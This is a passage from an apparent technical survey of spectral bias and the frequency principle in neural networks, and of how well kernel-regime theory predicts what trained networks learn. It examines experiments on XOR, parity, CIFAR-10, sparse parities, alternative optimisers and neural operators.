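How close a network comes to the minimiser also depends on how long it trains. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ in both 2019 settings, although small initial weights make training much slower. With 16,000 neurons and evenly spaced points, the pattern that alternates in sign takes about 8 million steps to shrink by a factor of e in the first setting and about 600 in the second. With 500 neurons it takes 32 times as long, because these networks lack the factor 1/√m and their kernel therefore grows with the width. Some of the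 gap at small widths may therefore come from unfinished training. This effect is probably small for smooth data, which contain little of the alternating pattern.

### Two inputs

The XOR tests compare the two functions over the whole square [−1, 1]². In the 2019 run, the output weights were normal with variance 1, each input weight component was normal with variance 0.49, and the breakpoints were uniform on [−4, 4]. Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's output against the minimiser at 1,600 evenly spaced points, and the values matched closely. The gap again shrank as width increased. A five-point dataset without XOR's symmetry gave similar results. Luo and colleagues later repeated the XOR test with 80,000 neurons, and Zhang and colleagues with 160,000. The largest network has 640,000 parameters for four training points, a much higher ratio than networks used in practice have.

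The two-dimensional runs are the most relevant to the term that the frequency formula leaves out, which comes from the rotation of the input weight vectors. We can calculate it for the 2019 network by averaging over all directions. On the scale where the other two terms of the kernel are A‖x − x′‖³/9 and −B‖x − x′‖, rotation adds

−(⟨a²⟩/3) ‖x − x′‖ (x·x′ + p²),

where p is the distance from the origin to the straight line through x and x′. (There is also a multiple of x·x′, which cancels for XOR.)

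This omitted term supplies about 55% of the kernel matrix's eigenvalue for the XOR outputs, so the network should learn the four outputs about 2.2 times as fast as the frequency formula predicts. Including the term hardly changes the final function, though. The prediction falls from 0.294 to 0.285 at (0.5, 0.5) and from 0.516 to 0.501 at (1, 0.5). These differences are hard to see in a plot whose axes run from −1 to 1.

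Leaving out the term did little harm in the XOR tests, but the term is not necessarily small. All the candidate kernels give similar functions inside the square because the symmetry of the four points largely determines the function there. For the same reason, the ‖x‖ and ‖x‖³ splines are hard to tell apart in the XOR plots. The five-point dataset is more informative, but the evidence from it is only one pair of plots and a scatter diagram.

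### Measuring the error against width

Jin and Montúfar tested this more quantitatively by measuring the largest difference between the trained network and the minimiser on a grid covering the data. In one series, they drew the initial input weights and biases from a normal distribution with variance 1. They trained networks of 20 to 1,280 neurons, with five random starts at each width, and the difference fell roughly as 1/√m, or by a factor of 8 over this range. They found the same rate with uniform initial weights, for which the minimiser is a natural cubic spline, and in networks with two inputs and up to 2,560 neurons.

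No single learning speed γ(ω) exists for normal initial weights, so Jin and Montúfar minimised the curvature penalty directly. They divided the interval [−2, 2] into 200 pieces, replaced the second derivative with finite differences and solved the resulting linear system. The agreement between the trained networks and this solution supports the weighted-curvature result in a case that the Fourier energy does not cover.

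However, their measured rate does not test the rest of the frequency formula, because their initial output weights are so small that the straight-line term of γ and the rotation term both vanish in the limit.

With two inputs, the reference function was also less independent of the network. Jin and Montúfar found the penalty on hyperplanes hard to minimise numerically, so they solved for the changes in output weight on a grid of input weights and biases, which in effect gives a network with regularly placed neurons. Comparing this network with randomly initialised ones tests how fast they approach the infinite-width limit, but not whether that limit is a polyharmonic spline.

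Training stopped when the loss changed by no more than 10⁻⁸ between steps. This rule can end training before the network has fully fitted the patterns it learns slowly. For example, if the remaining error shrinks by 0.01% per step, its typical size at the data points is still about 0.01 when training stops. In very wide networks, this error could exceed the error due to finite width.

### Recent work and higher dimensions

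Recent papers on the frequency principle address related questions but don't repeat these comparisons. Wang and Gu survey the formula of Luo and colleagues, but in their own 2026 experiments they train models with fixed polynomial and trigonometric bases instead of neural networks. Zhai studies the order in which networks learn frequencies, not the final function. Wang and Gu also cite work by Bowman and Montúfar that bounds how far a finite network departs from the infinite-width dynamics, under conditions on its width and the number of samples.

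These comparisons use at most two inputs. With as many frequencies per axis as Zhang and colleagues used for two inputs, three inputs would require about 13.7 million frequencies. For ReLU networks, the closed form avoids this problem, requiring only 1,011 linear equations for ten inputs and 1,000 training points. A ten-input comparison would also test the simplified formula more severely, because a weight vector with ten components can rotate in nine directions but change its length in only one.

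## Experiments: targets and datasets with high and low frequencies

The simulations above compare trained networks with the predicted function on a few points. Other experiments vary the target and measure the test error. If training favours low frequencies, networks should predict well when low frequencies dominate the target and badly when high frequencies do. The best-known of these experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and use small networks.

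### Sine waves of increasing frequency

Luo and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 5,000 hidden neurons on 20 uniform samples of sin(2πvx) between x = 0 and x = 1. They trained until the mean squared training error fell below 10⁻⁶, and found that the error on 500 test points rose with the frequency v.

The samples were enough to identify v, because by the Nyquist sampling theorem, 20 evenly spaced samples per unit length determine any signal whose frequencies are all below 10 cycles per unit. But recovering the signal requires excluding all higher frequencies, and the network mixes in aliases instead. If the network joins the points with straight lines, the earlier table for 20 points on a circle gives the resulting error, ignoring the ends of the interval. At v = 8, this error is 25% of the target's mean square, and a cubic spline would reduce it to 6%.

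This experiment isolates the effect of frequency well because it changes only the frequency of the target. But any speed profile that decreases with frequency also predicts that the error will rise with target frequency, as does linear interpolation between the data points. A rising error therefore supports the trend predicted by the theory but does not test the formula for γ.

### Parity

The parity function multiplies inputs that are each +1 or −1. Ten inputs give 1,024 cases, which are the corners of a ten-dimensional cube. At these corners xⱼ = sin(πxⱼ/2), so parity is a product of ten sine waves. Along each axis, a wave with frequency above π/2 has the same values at the corners as a lower-frequency wave, up to a sign. Parity therefore has the highest frequency distinguishable at the corners along every axis at once.

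In 2019, Xu and colleagues trained a tanh network with hidden layers of 500 and 100 neurons on 200 randomly chosen corners. The network fitted them but generalised badly. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues measured this failure in a three-layer network, which classified all the training points correctly but only 38% of the test points.

The 38% accuracy is clearly worse than chance, although they describe it as no better. On the 824 corners left over in the 2019 design, random guessing would almost always score between 45% and 55%, and reversing all the network's predictions would have given 62%.

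This happens because changing any one input reverses the parity, so the ten nearest neighbours of every corner have the opposite label. With 200 training points, an unseen corner has on average two of these neighbours in the training set, and 89% of unseen corners have at least one. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training point is therefore right only about 11% of the time. A smooth interpolant makes a milder version of this mistake because it also depends on points further away, including about nine training points that differ in two inputs and have the same label as the unseen corner.

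Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to aliasing. On 200 random corners, parity correlates by chance with each of the other 1,023 products of inputs, with a magnitude of about 0.06. Many of these products involve only a few inputs and vary slowly, and the network uses them to fit the labels.

### Energy and chance

In the kernel regime, we can say exactly when interpolation does worse than chance. Take n points with labels of +1 or −1, and let f₋ᵢ be the function that training from zero reaches when we leave out point i. A standard identity for kernel interpolation gives

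yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = (K⁻¹Y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ,

where K is the kernel matrix of all n points. Multiplying by yᵢ(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ and adding up over the points gives

Σᵢ (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ yᵢ f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = Σᵢ (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ − YᵀK⁻¹Y.

The last term is the kernel-norm energy of the least-energy function through all n labels. The term before it is the average of this energy over labels chosen by fair coin tosses. The product yᵢf₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is positive when the prediction has the correct sign. So, on a weighted average, the predictions agree with the left-out labels if the labels have less energy than the coin-toss average, and disagree if they have more.

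If learning slows as the number of inputs in a product grows, no labelling of the 1,024 corners has more energy than parity.

This calculation assumes a fixed kernel, which the parity experiments did not have. The 2019 network started from small weights, was far from infinitely wide and was trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps. The 38% is therefore consistent with the direction the theory predicts, but it does not test the energy formula. Nor does it show that networks in general cannot learn parity, because some whose features change during training can, as the next section describes.

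### Random labels

Luo and colleagues extend the argument to randomly labelled data. Such labels have large high-frequency components, so every function that fits both the training and the test labels has large energy, and the bound allows a large error. Without running a new test, they offer this as an explanation of earlier experiments in which networks fitted random labels but could not predict new ones.

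The failure is weak evidence for a frequency bias. If the labels are independent of the inputs, no method can predict unseen labels, whatever its bias. Parity is more informative because a simple rule determines the labels and the network fails to learn it.

Random labels are more useful as a baseline. Comparing YᵀK⁻¹Y for a dataset's real labels and for shuffled labels would show how strongly the kernel favours the real ones. This requires only the kernel matrix and no Fourier transform.

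### Measuring a spectrum with thousands of inputs

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. Even with two frequencies per axis, a full Fourier transform would have more than 10⁹²⁴ components. Xu and colleagues instead choose a single direction p, usually the one along which the images vary most (the first principal component), and compute

ŷ(ω) = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ e^(−iω p·xᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if image i belongs to a chosen class and 0 otherwise.

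Two images with the same value of p·x contribute the same wave, so the result depends only on the average label at each position along p. Variation in the other 3,071 directions can cancel out completely. In the XOR problem, for example, the two corners at x₁ = 1 have opposite labels, as do the two at x₁ = −1, so the spectrum along the x₁ axis is zero at every frequency even though the function itself is not zero.

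The principal component is also a less natural choice of direction for parity than for images. The corners of a cube vary equally in every direction, so the principal component of 200 random corners depends only on which corners were drawn.

Coding the labels as 0 and 1 creates a further problem. If a random tenth of 50,000 images had the label 1, the spectrum would be 0.1 at ω = 0 and would fall off like the spectrum of the image positions along p, down to a noise level of about 0.0014. Low frequencies would dominate even though the labels were random. We can therefore learn little about the labels from a low-frequency peak without comparing it with the peak for shuffled labels, and the published plots do not include this comparison.

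In 2018, Xu and colleagues followed only the peaks of the Fourier transform during training, because the transform treats the data as periodic, which distorts components away from the peaks.

Their second method, from 2019, uses all directions at once. It splits each label into a low-frequency part, which is a weighted average of the labels in the dataset, and a high-frequency part, which is the remainder. The weight of image j for image i is proportional to exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2δ). For the values of δ that they report, the error in the low-frequency part fell faster than the error in the high-frequency part, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This is better evidence about the order of learning, but it divides the spectrum into only two parts. *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster* (2020) acknowledges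 that high dimensionality makes it hard to examine a learned function over the whole Fourier domain.

### CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues contrast parity with CIFAR-10. A network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer scored 68% on test images, where chance is 10%. Along the principal component, low frequencies dominated the target's spectrum, and the network reproduced them better than the high ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, intuitively, low frequencies dominate because a small change to an image rarely changes what it shows.

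Given the problems above, that reason is more convincing than the spectrum. The comparison with parity is also loose, because the two experiments differ in their inputs, architectures and amounts of data as well as in frequency. "Absence of overfitting" is only partly accurate, because in the CIFAR-10 run that Xu and colleagues reported in 2019, a larger convolutional network reached 98% accuracy on the training images and 72% on the test images.

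As with parity, nobody checked whether the kernel stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues argue that the mechanism also applies to general deep networks, for which NTK theory can fail drastically. If so, their experiments support a broad preference for low frequencies but cannot confirm the energy derived from the kernel theory.

### Frequencies within and between classes

Measurements on more accurate classifiers complicate the idea of a low-frequency target. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) used two substitutes for the full Fourier transform. The first added a wave to the training labels, usually one that varied with the norm of the image vector, and recorded when the network began to fit it. CIFAR-10 networks fitted slow waves almost immediately but did not learn the fastest ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given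 frequency more readily.

The second method takes the Fourier transform of the network's output probabilities along straight lines between pairs of test images, usually with 50 to 100 blended images on each line. On CIFAR-10, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used 200 image pairs from each class and 200 from each combination of two classes. More accurate networks had less high-frequency content on lines within a class and more on lines between classes. The same pattern appeared with longer training, more data, better architectures and most forms of data augmentation.

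On ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, the gap in frequency between the two kinds of line also grew during training. In some architectures, though, the frequencies within classes rose too, but more slowly. ResNet50, a standard network, had higher frequencies within the more varied classes.

An accurate classifier is thus nearly flat within each class and changes sharply at the boundaries, like the square wave in the section on statistical theory. The square wave had infinite energy, but interpolation predicted it well except near the jumps. A single spectrum for the whole input space combines the flat regions with the boundaries, so it cannot show whether the high frequencies occur at the boundaries.

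Part of the trend may come from measuring probabilities. Under the cross-entropy loss, a network's raw outputs tend to keep growing after it classifies the training images correctly. Larger raw outputs make the probabilities flatter within classes and steeper between them, even if the boundaries do not move.

### Polynomials in place of waves

More recent work measures real targets in a basis that suits kernels on images. For *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, the building blocks are polynomials in the data's principal components. If γᵢ is the variance along component i, a polynomial with degree αᵢ in that component has approximately the eigenvalue

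λ = c_ℓ · Πᵢ γᵢ^αᵢ,

where ℓ is the total degree and c_ℓ depends on the kernel. A "low-frequency" pattern is then one of low degree in directions where the images vary strongly. Both conditions matter. Suppose c₁ = c₂ = 1 and the variances of two components are 0.1 and 0.001. A quadratic function of the first has eigenvalue 0.01 and a linear function of the second has 0.001, so the kernel learns the curved function first.

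The researchers reduced real image datasets to two classes and decomposed the labels in this basis. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap slightly, and measuring each one separately would count some of the power twice. They therefore made the polynomials orthogonal on the sample, starting with the lowest degrees. Using only this decomposition and the data's covariance matrix, they predicted how the test error of kernel regression falls as the training set grows. The predictions were accurate on several image datasets, including ImageNet.

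This is a stricter test than the CIFAR-10 spectrum because it checks the predicted size of the error on real labels. The approximation has trouble with narrow kernels, as mentioned earlier, and also breaks down for data that are far from Gaussian. It was less accurate on handwritten digits and tables of measurements than on photographs. For the NTK of a ReLU network, it also requires data that vary in many directions.

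The test concerns kernel regression, not trained networks. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three-layer ReLU networks whose features changed during training. These networks learned the polynomials in the predicted order, but the training time grew as λ^(−1/2), not as λ^(−1) as in the kernel regime. A network can therefore learn patterns in the order predicted from the kernel without following the kernel's dynamics, so the order of learning on CIFAR-10 is not enough to establish kernel dynamics either.

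### A scientific target that is smooth

Physics provides targets whose smoothness one can check separately. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, used networks to reconstruct correlators, functions that describe how quantities at different points vary together in systems such as a magnet at its critical temperature. On a line, a correlator G(z) satisfies the crossing equation

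G(z) = (z/(1 − z))^(2Δ) G(1 − z), for z between 0 and 1,

where Δ is a known constant. Infinitely many functions satisfy it.

Ghosh and colleagues trained tanh or GELU networks with two or three hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons to satisfy this equation at 200 to 400 points. They also supplied the behaviour near z = 0 and one exact value, usually at z = 0.3. Across many theories, the networks reproduced the known correlators to within a few percent. ReLU networks, which have a weaker bias towards smoothness, did worse.

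In one of the simplest cases, with Δ = 1/4, the exact value at z = 0.5 is 2.707, and 100 training runs gave 2.738 ± 0.005. The results were closer to each other than to the exact value. We would expect this if training consistently selects one smooth function that is close to the target but not equal to it.

The task is also easier than it sounds, because the crossing equation turns the value at 0.3 into a value at 0.7. The network only has to supply the factor N(z) in G(z) = 1 + (z/(1 − z))^(2Δ) N(z). Interpolating N linearly between the two known points gives 2.692 at z = 0.5, which is closer than the networks came. For the same kind of correlator with Δ = 1.618, the networks were closer than the straight line. They gave 2.120 and the line gives 2.168, while the exact value is 2.106.

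Ghosh and colleagues also measured smoothness without networks, by comparing exact correlators with altered versions that still satisfied the crossing equation and had the same fixed value. Versions with large alterations were less smooth than the exact correlators by every measure. For small alterations, the measures disagreed. In one example, the altered version scored 2.04 and the exact correlator 2.27, where lower means smoother. The exact correlators are therefore very smooth, but they do not minimise any of the measures tried so far.

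Ghosh and colleagues also replaced the network with a polynomial, fitted with a penalty that multiplied the squared coefficient of order n by μ^(2n). Setting μ = 1.23 gave reasonable fits for some correlators, but very accurate fits required μ = 1.6 for the two-dimensional Ising model of a magnet and μ = 5 for the three-dimensional one. Accuracy therefore depends on how steeply the penalty rises with n, even when the target is smooth. The networks needed no such adjustment for each target, but they were narrow and trained with Adam, so their success does not show that they minimised the energy of a fixed kernel.

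## Networks outside the kernel regime

Deep networks also learn low frequencies first where NTK theory fails, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that training leads to a low-frequency fit there too. This infers the end point of training from the order of learning, but the proof of the minimisation theorem relies on a fixed kernel and does not use that order.

### When the kernel moves

The equation of motion for the output holds at any width, but K may now change with time. Adding up all the changes since the start of training gives

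f(x, t) − h_ini(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ ∫₀ᵗ K_s(x, xᵢ) u(xᵢ, s) ds,

where K_s is the kernel at time s and u is the error. If K is fixed, it comes out of the integral and leaves n fixed functions of x. If it moves, those functions depend on the whole course of training and therefore on the training outputs. Researchers call such a change feature learning, because the network changes the functions it combines as well as their coefficients. The final output is then generally no longer linear in the training outputs.

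A single ReLU neuron shows how speeds change. With output weight a and input weight size r, it changes the slope of the output by s = ar at its breakpoint. If g is the rate at which the loss falls as s increases, gradient flow gives

ds/dt = (a² + r²) g.

In the kernel regime, a² + r² stays at its initial value. If a and r start small and equal, a² + r² equals 2s, so the neuron learns faster as its contribution grows. If g = 1 − s and s starts at 0.0001, s takes 4.6 units of time to reach 0.5 and spends half of that time below 0.01. A long plateau followed by rapid learning is common outside the kernel regime.

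Outside the kernel regime, no fixed learning speed γ(ω) describes training, and the derivation of the weighted Fourier energy no longer applies. Networks may still learn low frequencies first, but that has to be shown separately.

### A penalty on total bending

For networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights, the penalty is known exactly. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, considered two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width. They measured the cost of a network as half the sum of its squared weights, with biases free. In one dimension, the least cost of a function h is

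max( ∫ |h″(x)| dx, |h′(−∞) + h′(+∞)| ).

The integral comes from the same product ar. A neuron that changes the output's slope by |ar| adds (a² + r²)/2 to the weight penalty, which is at least |ar| and equals it when |a| = |r|. Summing |ar| over the neurons gives the total change of slope. The other term matters for functions that are nearly straight. A line of slope 1 has no bends but still has a penalty of 2, because it takes two neurons facing in opposite directions.

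In the kernel regime, a slope change incurs a smaller penalty when many neurons share it, which is why the curvature penalty contains a square. When r can grow together with a, sharing does not reduce the penalty, and an absolute value replaces the square.

For the earlier points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), any interpolant has an average slope of 1 over the first gap and −1 over the second, so its slope must change by at least 2 in total. Two straight lines that meet at x = 1 and continue outwards reach this minimum. They are the only solution here, because a slope that varied within a gap would exceed 1 or fall below −1 somewhere, making the total change greater than 2.

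| Curve through the three points | ∫ \|h″\| dx | Value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| straight lines, continued outwards | 2 | −1 |
| natural cubic spline | 3 | −1.5 |
| kernel prediction for A = B = 1 | 3.75 | −0.375 |
| straight lines, flat outside the data | 4 | 0 |

The last row is the kernel prediction when the movement of breakpoints dominates (A = 0). It matches the least-weight solution between the data points but has twice the weight. The two extra corners at the ends of the data account for all of the excess.

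No weighting of frequencies can reproduce the penalty ∫|h″|. A function with one corner where the slope changes by 2 has ∫|h″| = 2, and so does a function with two corners, a distance D apart, where the slope changes by 1 each. The squared magnitude of the Fourier transform of h″ is 4 at every frequency ω for the single corner and 2 + 2cos(ωD) for the pair, which is never more than 4 and usually less. Any weighted Fourier energy that is finite for both is therefore smaller for the pair.

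The weighted Fourier energy has only one minimiser, but the least-weight penalty can have infinitely many. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0), the slope has to fall from 1 to −1 between x = 1 and x = 2, but it can do so in many ways, so the value at x = 1.5 can be anything from 1 to 1.5. Savarese and colleagues saw this when they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons on ten points, with a small penalty on the weights. Both networks reached the minimum cost, 4.35, with visibly different functions.

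For multiple inputs, Ongie et al. (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, proved that the penalty uses the same hyperplane integrals as Jin and Montúfar's, but adds up their absolute values instead of their squares. The function max(0, x₁) has infinite energy in the kernel regime when there are two or more inputs, but its penalty here is 1 in any dimension, because one neuron computes it.

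These results describe least-weight fits, which gradient descent without a weight penalty may not find. But they show that a network can be biased towards simple functions without minimising any weighted Fourier energy.

### High-frequency targets that networks can learn

The k-sparse parity function is the parity of k of the n inputs, so it has the highest distinguishable frequency along those k axes and is constant along the others. The learner has no prior information about which inputs are relevant.

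A kernel method needs many samples for this task. With N training points, its prediction is a linear combination of the N functions K(·, xᵢ), so it lies in a space of dimension at most N. The C(n, k) possible parities are orthogonal and have unit norm, so the squared norms of their projections onto this space sum to at most N, and the average squared error over all parities is at least 1 − N/C(n, k). *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) states that an error of at most ε on every parity therefore requires at least (1 − ε)C(n, k) samples, even if the method may choose its inputs in advance. For n = 30, k = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is about 24,700 samples.

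Networks that learn features are not bound by this limit. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on up to 30 inputs with k of 2, 3 or 4. For every combination of their main architectures, batch sizes, losses and initialisations, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates tried.

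These runs drew fresh examples at every step, so the step counts do not show a saving in data. The size of the networks is better evidence. A ReLU network with 30 inputs and 10 hidden neurons has about 320 parameters, so its kernel at initialisation combines at most about 320 functions. By the argument above, with 320 in place of N, that kernel would leave an average squared error of more than 98% on the 27,405 parities with k = 4, even with unlimited data.

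The gradient indicates which inputs are relevant. When the output is close to zero, the gradient for input weight i is proportional to the average of y xᵢ σ′(w·x). If i is relevant, y xᵢ is a product of k − 1 inputs because xᵢ² = 1; otherwise, it is a product of k + 1. A neuron's on-off pattern usually correlates more strongly with the shorter product. For a neuron with 31 equal input weights and no bias, the gradient is 29 times as large for relevant inputs as for irrelevant ones when k = 2, and 9 times as large when k = 4. For relevant inputs, the gradient is 29 times smaller when k = 4 than when k = 2, which is one reason why learning takes longer for larger k.

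Barak and colleagues found that the number of training steps grew roughly as n^(O(k)) on small problems. The test error stayed near chance for most of training and then dropped suddenly, although the relevant weights had been growing throughout. If training were a random search, some runs would have succeeded early by luck, but none of a million did.

More recent work directly studies how much data networks need. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) trained networks with noisy gradient descent on fixed datasets and found that error dropped sharply as the dataset grew. Moderate noise reduced the number of samples required. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that networks need on the order of n^(k/2) samples for k ≥ 2, which is 900, up to a constant, for n = 30 and k = 4. Larger models can often learn from fewer. *Transformers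 Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) proves that transformers can learn the case k = 2.

Sparse parities have high frequency but a simple structure. A parity of k inputs depends only on their sum, which takes k + 1 values, and it changes sign from each value to the next. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses this to build a parity from k + 1 neurons that each switch between −1 and 1. For k = 4, ReLU neurons can represent the parity as a zigzag function of the sum, with a least-weight cost of at most 12 regardless of the number of irrelevant inputs. Under a kernel that treats all n inputs alike and has K(x, x) = 1, the same parity's energy is at least C(n, 4), which is 27,405 for n = 30 and 487,635 for n = 60.

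A network can therefore learn a target that is not dominated by low frequencies, but the number of relevant inputs still matters. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that standard training already fails at moderately large n for the full parity, the kind of target in the ten-input test.

### Low frequencies first in general networks

The most general theoretical support for the frequency principle is *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, which covers any depth and does not assume a fixed kernel. Let R be the squared loss and R⁺ the part of it from frequencies above a cut-off Ω. Under gradient flow, R falls at the rate |∇R|², while R⁺ changes at a rate of at most |∇R⁺||∇R|. The share of the change that comes from high frequencies is therefore at most |∇R⁺|/|∇R|. If the activation function and the target have k bounded derivatives,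 the transforms of the network and its gradients decay at high frequencies, and the share is at most

C Ω^(−r), for any r from 1 to 2k − 1.

This bound holds from the start of training up to a chosen time. Similar bounds hold for later stages, with r at most k − 1. One covers any period in which the error at least halves, and its constant grows with the square root of the period's length. Another covers all of training if the parameters converge to a perfect fit at which the loss curves upwards in every direction. A network with redundant neurons will generally violate that condition, because some of its parameters can change without affecting its output.

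For ReLU, k = 1, so only the initial bound for the squared loss applies, with r = 1. This bound also requires the gradient to stay away from zero. Its constant C contains 1/|∇R|, so it becomes weak on a plateau such as the one in parity training.

Nobody has computed C for a real network. Without it, the theorem shows only that sufficiently high frequencies contribute little, and does not rank two given frequencies. The model of E and colleagues uses smooth Gaussian bumps, so it is compatible with a bound of this kind, yet it learned frequency 5 before frequency 1. Wang and Gu add that results on gradients or momentary changes differ from results on how long a frequency takes to reach a given error.

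The theory also assumes infinitely many data points with a smooth density and parameters that stay bounded. A continuous distribution of data leaves no gaps where interpolants could differ. The theorem therefore supports a version of the argument's first step, that networks learn high frequencies slowly, but it has no bearing on which interpolant a network learns from a finite sample.

Experiments support the ordering more directly. The same paper trained a tanh network with hidden layers of 200 and 50 neurons on 300 samples of a sum of 500 sine waves. Early in training, only the lowest of the main frequency peaks had a small relative error, and near the end, only high ones were still poorly fitted. Results were similar with Adam, and with the fourth power of the error as the loss and four hidden layers of 500 neurons. The target's amplitudes fell as frequency rose, so these runs alone can't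 show whether frequency or amplitude determined the order, but the earlier experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, with rising amplitudes, gave the same order. The three-layer ReLU networks in the previous section are clearer evidence, because their features changed and they still learned polynomials in the order the kernel predicts.

### Changing the optimiser

Optimisers offer a way to test whether the order of learning causes the low-frequency fit. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, studied methods that rescale each step using the network's gradients at all the training points. Write J for the matrix whose rows are these gradients. For an eigenvalue λ of the kernel matrix JJᵀ, the Levenberg–Marquardt method replaces the decay rate λ with

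λ/(λ + μ), where μ > 0 is a damping parameter.

As μ goes to zero, this becomes the Gauss–Newton method, and all patterns decay at the same rate. In practice, one ignores eigenvalues below a small threshold, so the corresponding patterns never decay.

In the kernel regime, this removes the order of learning without changing the end point. The change in the parameters for an error vector u is proportional to

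(μI + JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀu = Jᵀ(μI + JJᵀ)⁻¹u,

which is still a combination of the n gradient vectors. Training therefore ends at the same closest fitting parameters as ordinary gradient descent, and at the same least-energy function, apart from any ignored patterns. In the eight-point example, Gauss–Newton fits slow and fast waves equally quickly. It still divides the amplitude of sin x among its aliases in proportion to γ, so sin x again gets 95%.

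Zhang and colleagues' inference that the fit is low-frequency because low frequencies are learned first fails even for a fixed kernel. The kernel produces both the learning order and the low-frequency fit, and an optimiser can remove one without removing the other.

Jiang and colleagues confirmed the equal rates in a network with 80 hidden neurons trained on 100 points. Under Gauss–Newton, the errors at the first ten frequencies fell at the same rate until the network left the kernel regime, at which point the advantage ended.

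Jiang and colleagues also studied grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. On 1,000 handwritten digits, Levenberg–Marquardt shortened the delay but ended with lower test accuracy than first-order methods. Switching to AdamW, a variant of Adam, after 2,000 steps recovered the lost accuracy. With a transformer trained on modular addition, a version of Gauss–Newton stopped at about 45% validation accuracy, while Adam reached nearly 100%. They suggest that the preconditioned methods stay too close to the kernel regime. If so, the least-energy function approximated these targets poorly, and feature learning made the network accurate.

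Unlike gradient descent, Adam rescales each parameter's update separately. If these scales formed a fixed diagonal matrix Π, the kernel would become ∇f(x)·Π∇f(x′), and training would minimise Σⱼ (Δθⱼ)²/Πⱼⱼ instead of the ordinary squared distance. The learned function would still minimise an energy, but a different one. In practice Adam's scales change during training, so this result is only approximate.

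The Muon optimiser makes each weight matrix's update equally large in every direction. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) finds that this type of method learns the principal components of the data more evenly than gradient descent does, and *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes similar results. Principal components are not Fourier frequencies, so these results don't establish how Muon changes γ(ω).

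### Neural operators

Architecture can also remove the ordering. A neural operator learns a map from one function to another, such as from the forces on a system to its response. In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) trained five models to solve −u″ = f on a grid of 128 points, with new random forcings f at every step. They split the error in u into sine waves with wavenumber k.

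In the dense networks, which connect every grid point to every neuron, the error fell at the same rate and ended at the same level at all but the lowest wavenumbers. The relative error still grew with the wavenumber k because the true solution has a smaller amplitude at higher k. With smooth forcings, this amplitude falls roughly as 1/k⁴, so the same absolute error is about 10,000 times larger relative to the solution at k = 10 than at k = 1. A reader who saw only a plot of relative error could wrongly conclude that the network learned high wavenumbers more slowly.

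Fourier neural operators, which have separate weights for each wavenumber, can learn low wavenumbers before high ones, as usually described. With smooth forcings, the linear version learns each wavenumber at its own rate, and it learns high ones slowly because the training data contain little of them. For a single linear map trained by gradient flow, the rate at wavenumber k equals the variance of the forcing at k, so the map learns all wavenumbers at the same speed if they are equally strong in the forcing.

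Ainslie and colleagues explain the difference using the kernel near the end of training, including Adam's scales, and do not assume that the kernel stayed fixed before then. Error remains in the kernel's slow eigenvectors. These are single sine waves in the linear Fourier operator with smooth forcings, but in the dense networks they look like random mixtures of all wavenumbers, so each one spreads its error evenly across wavenumbers. The mixing persisted although the networks were trained with Adam. Adam's rescaling had largely stopped by late training, because the gradients for at least 93.5% of the parameters in the two nonlinear models had become too small for the rescaling to matter.

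The wavenumber k describes variation across the grid, whereas the ω in γ(ω) is a response frequency. The input here is the list of 128 forcing values, and the correct output is linear in it, so the target has no high response frequencies. The equal rates therefore do not contradict the formula for wide two-layer networks, but they rule out a general law that networks learn fine spatial detail last. Because every step used new forcings, the experiment does not show how such a network would interpolate between the points of a fixed training set.
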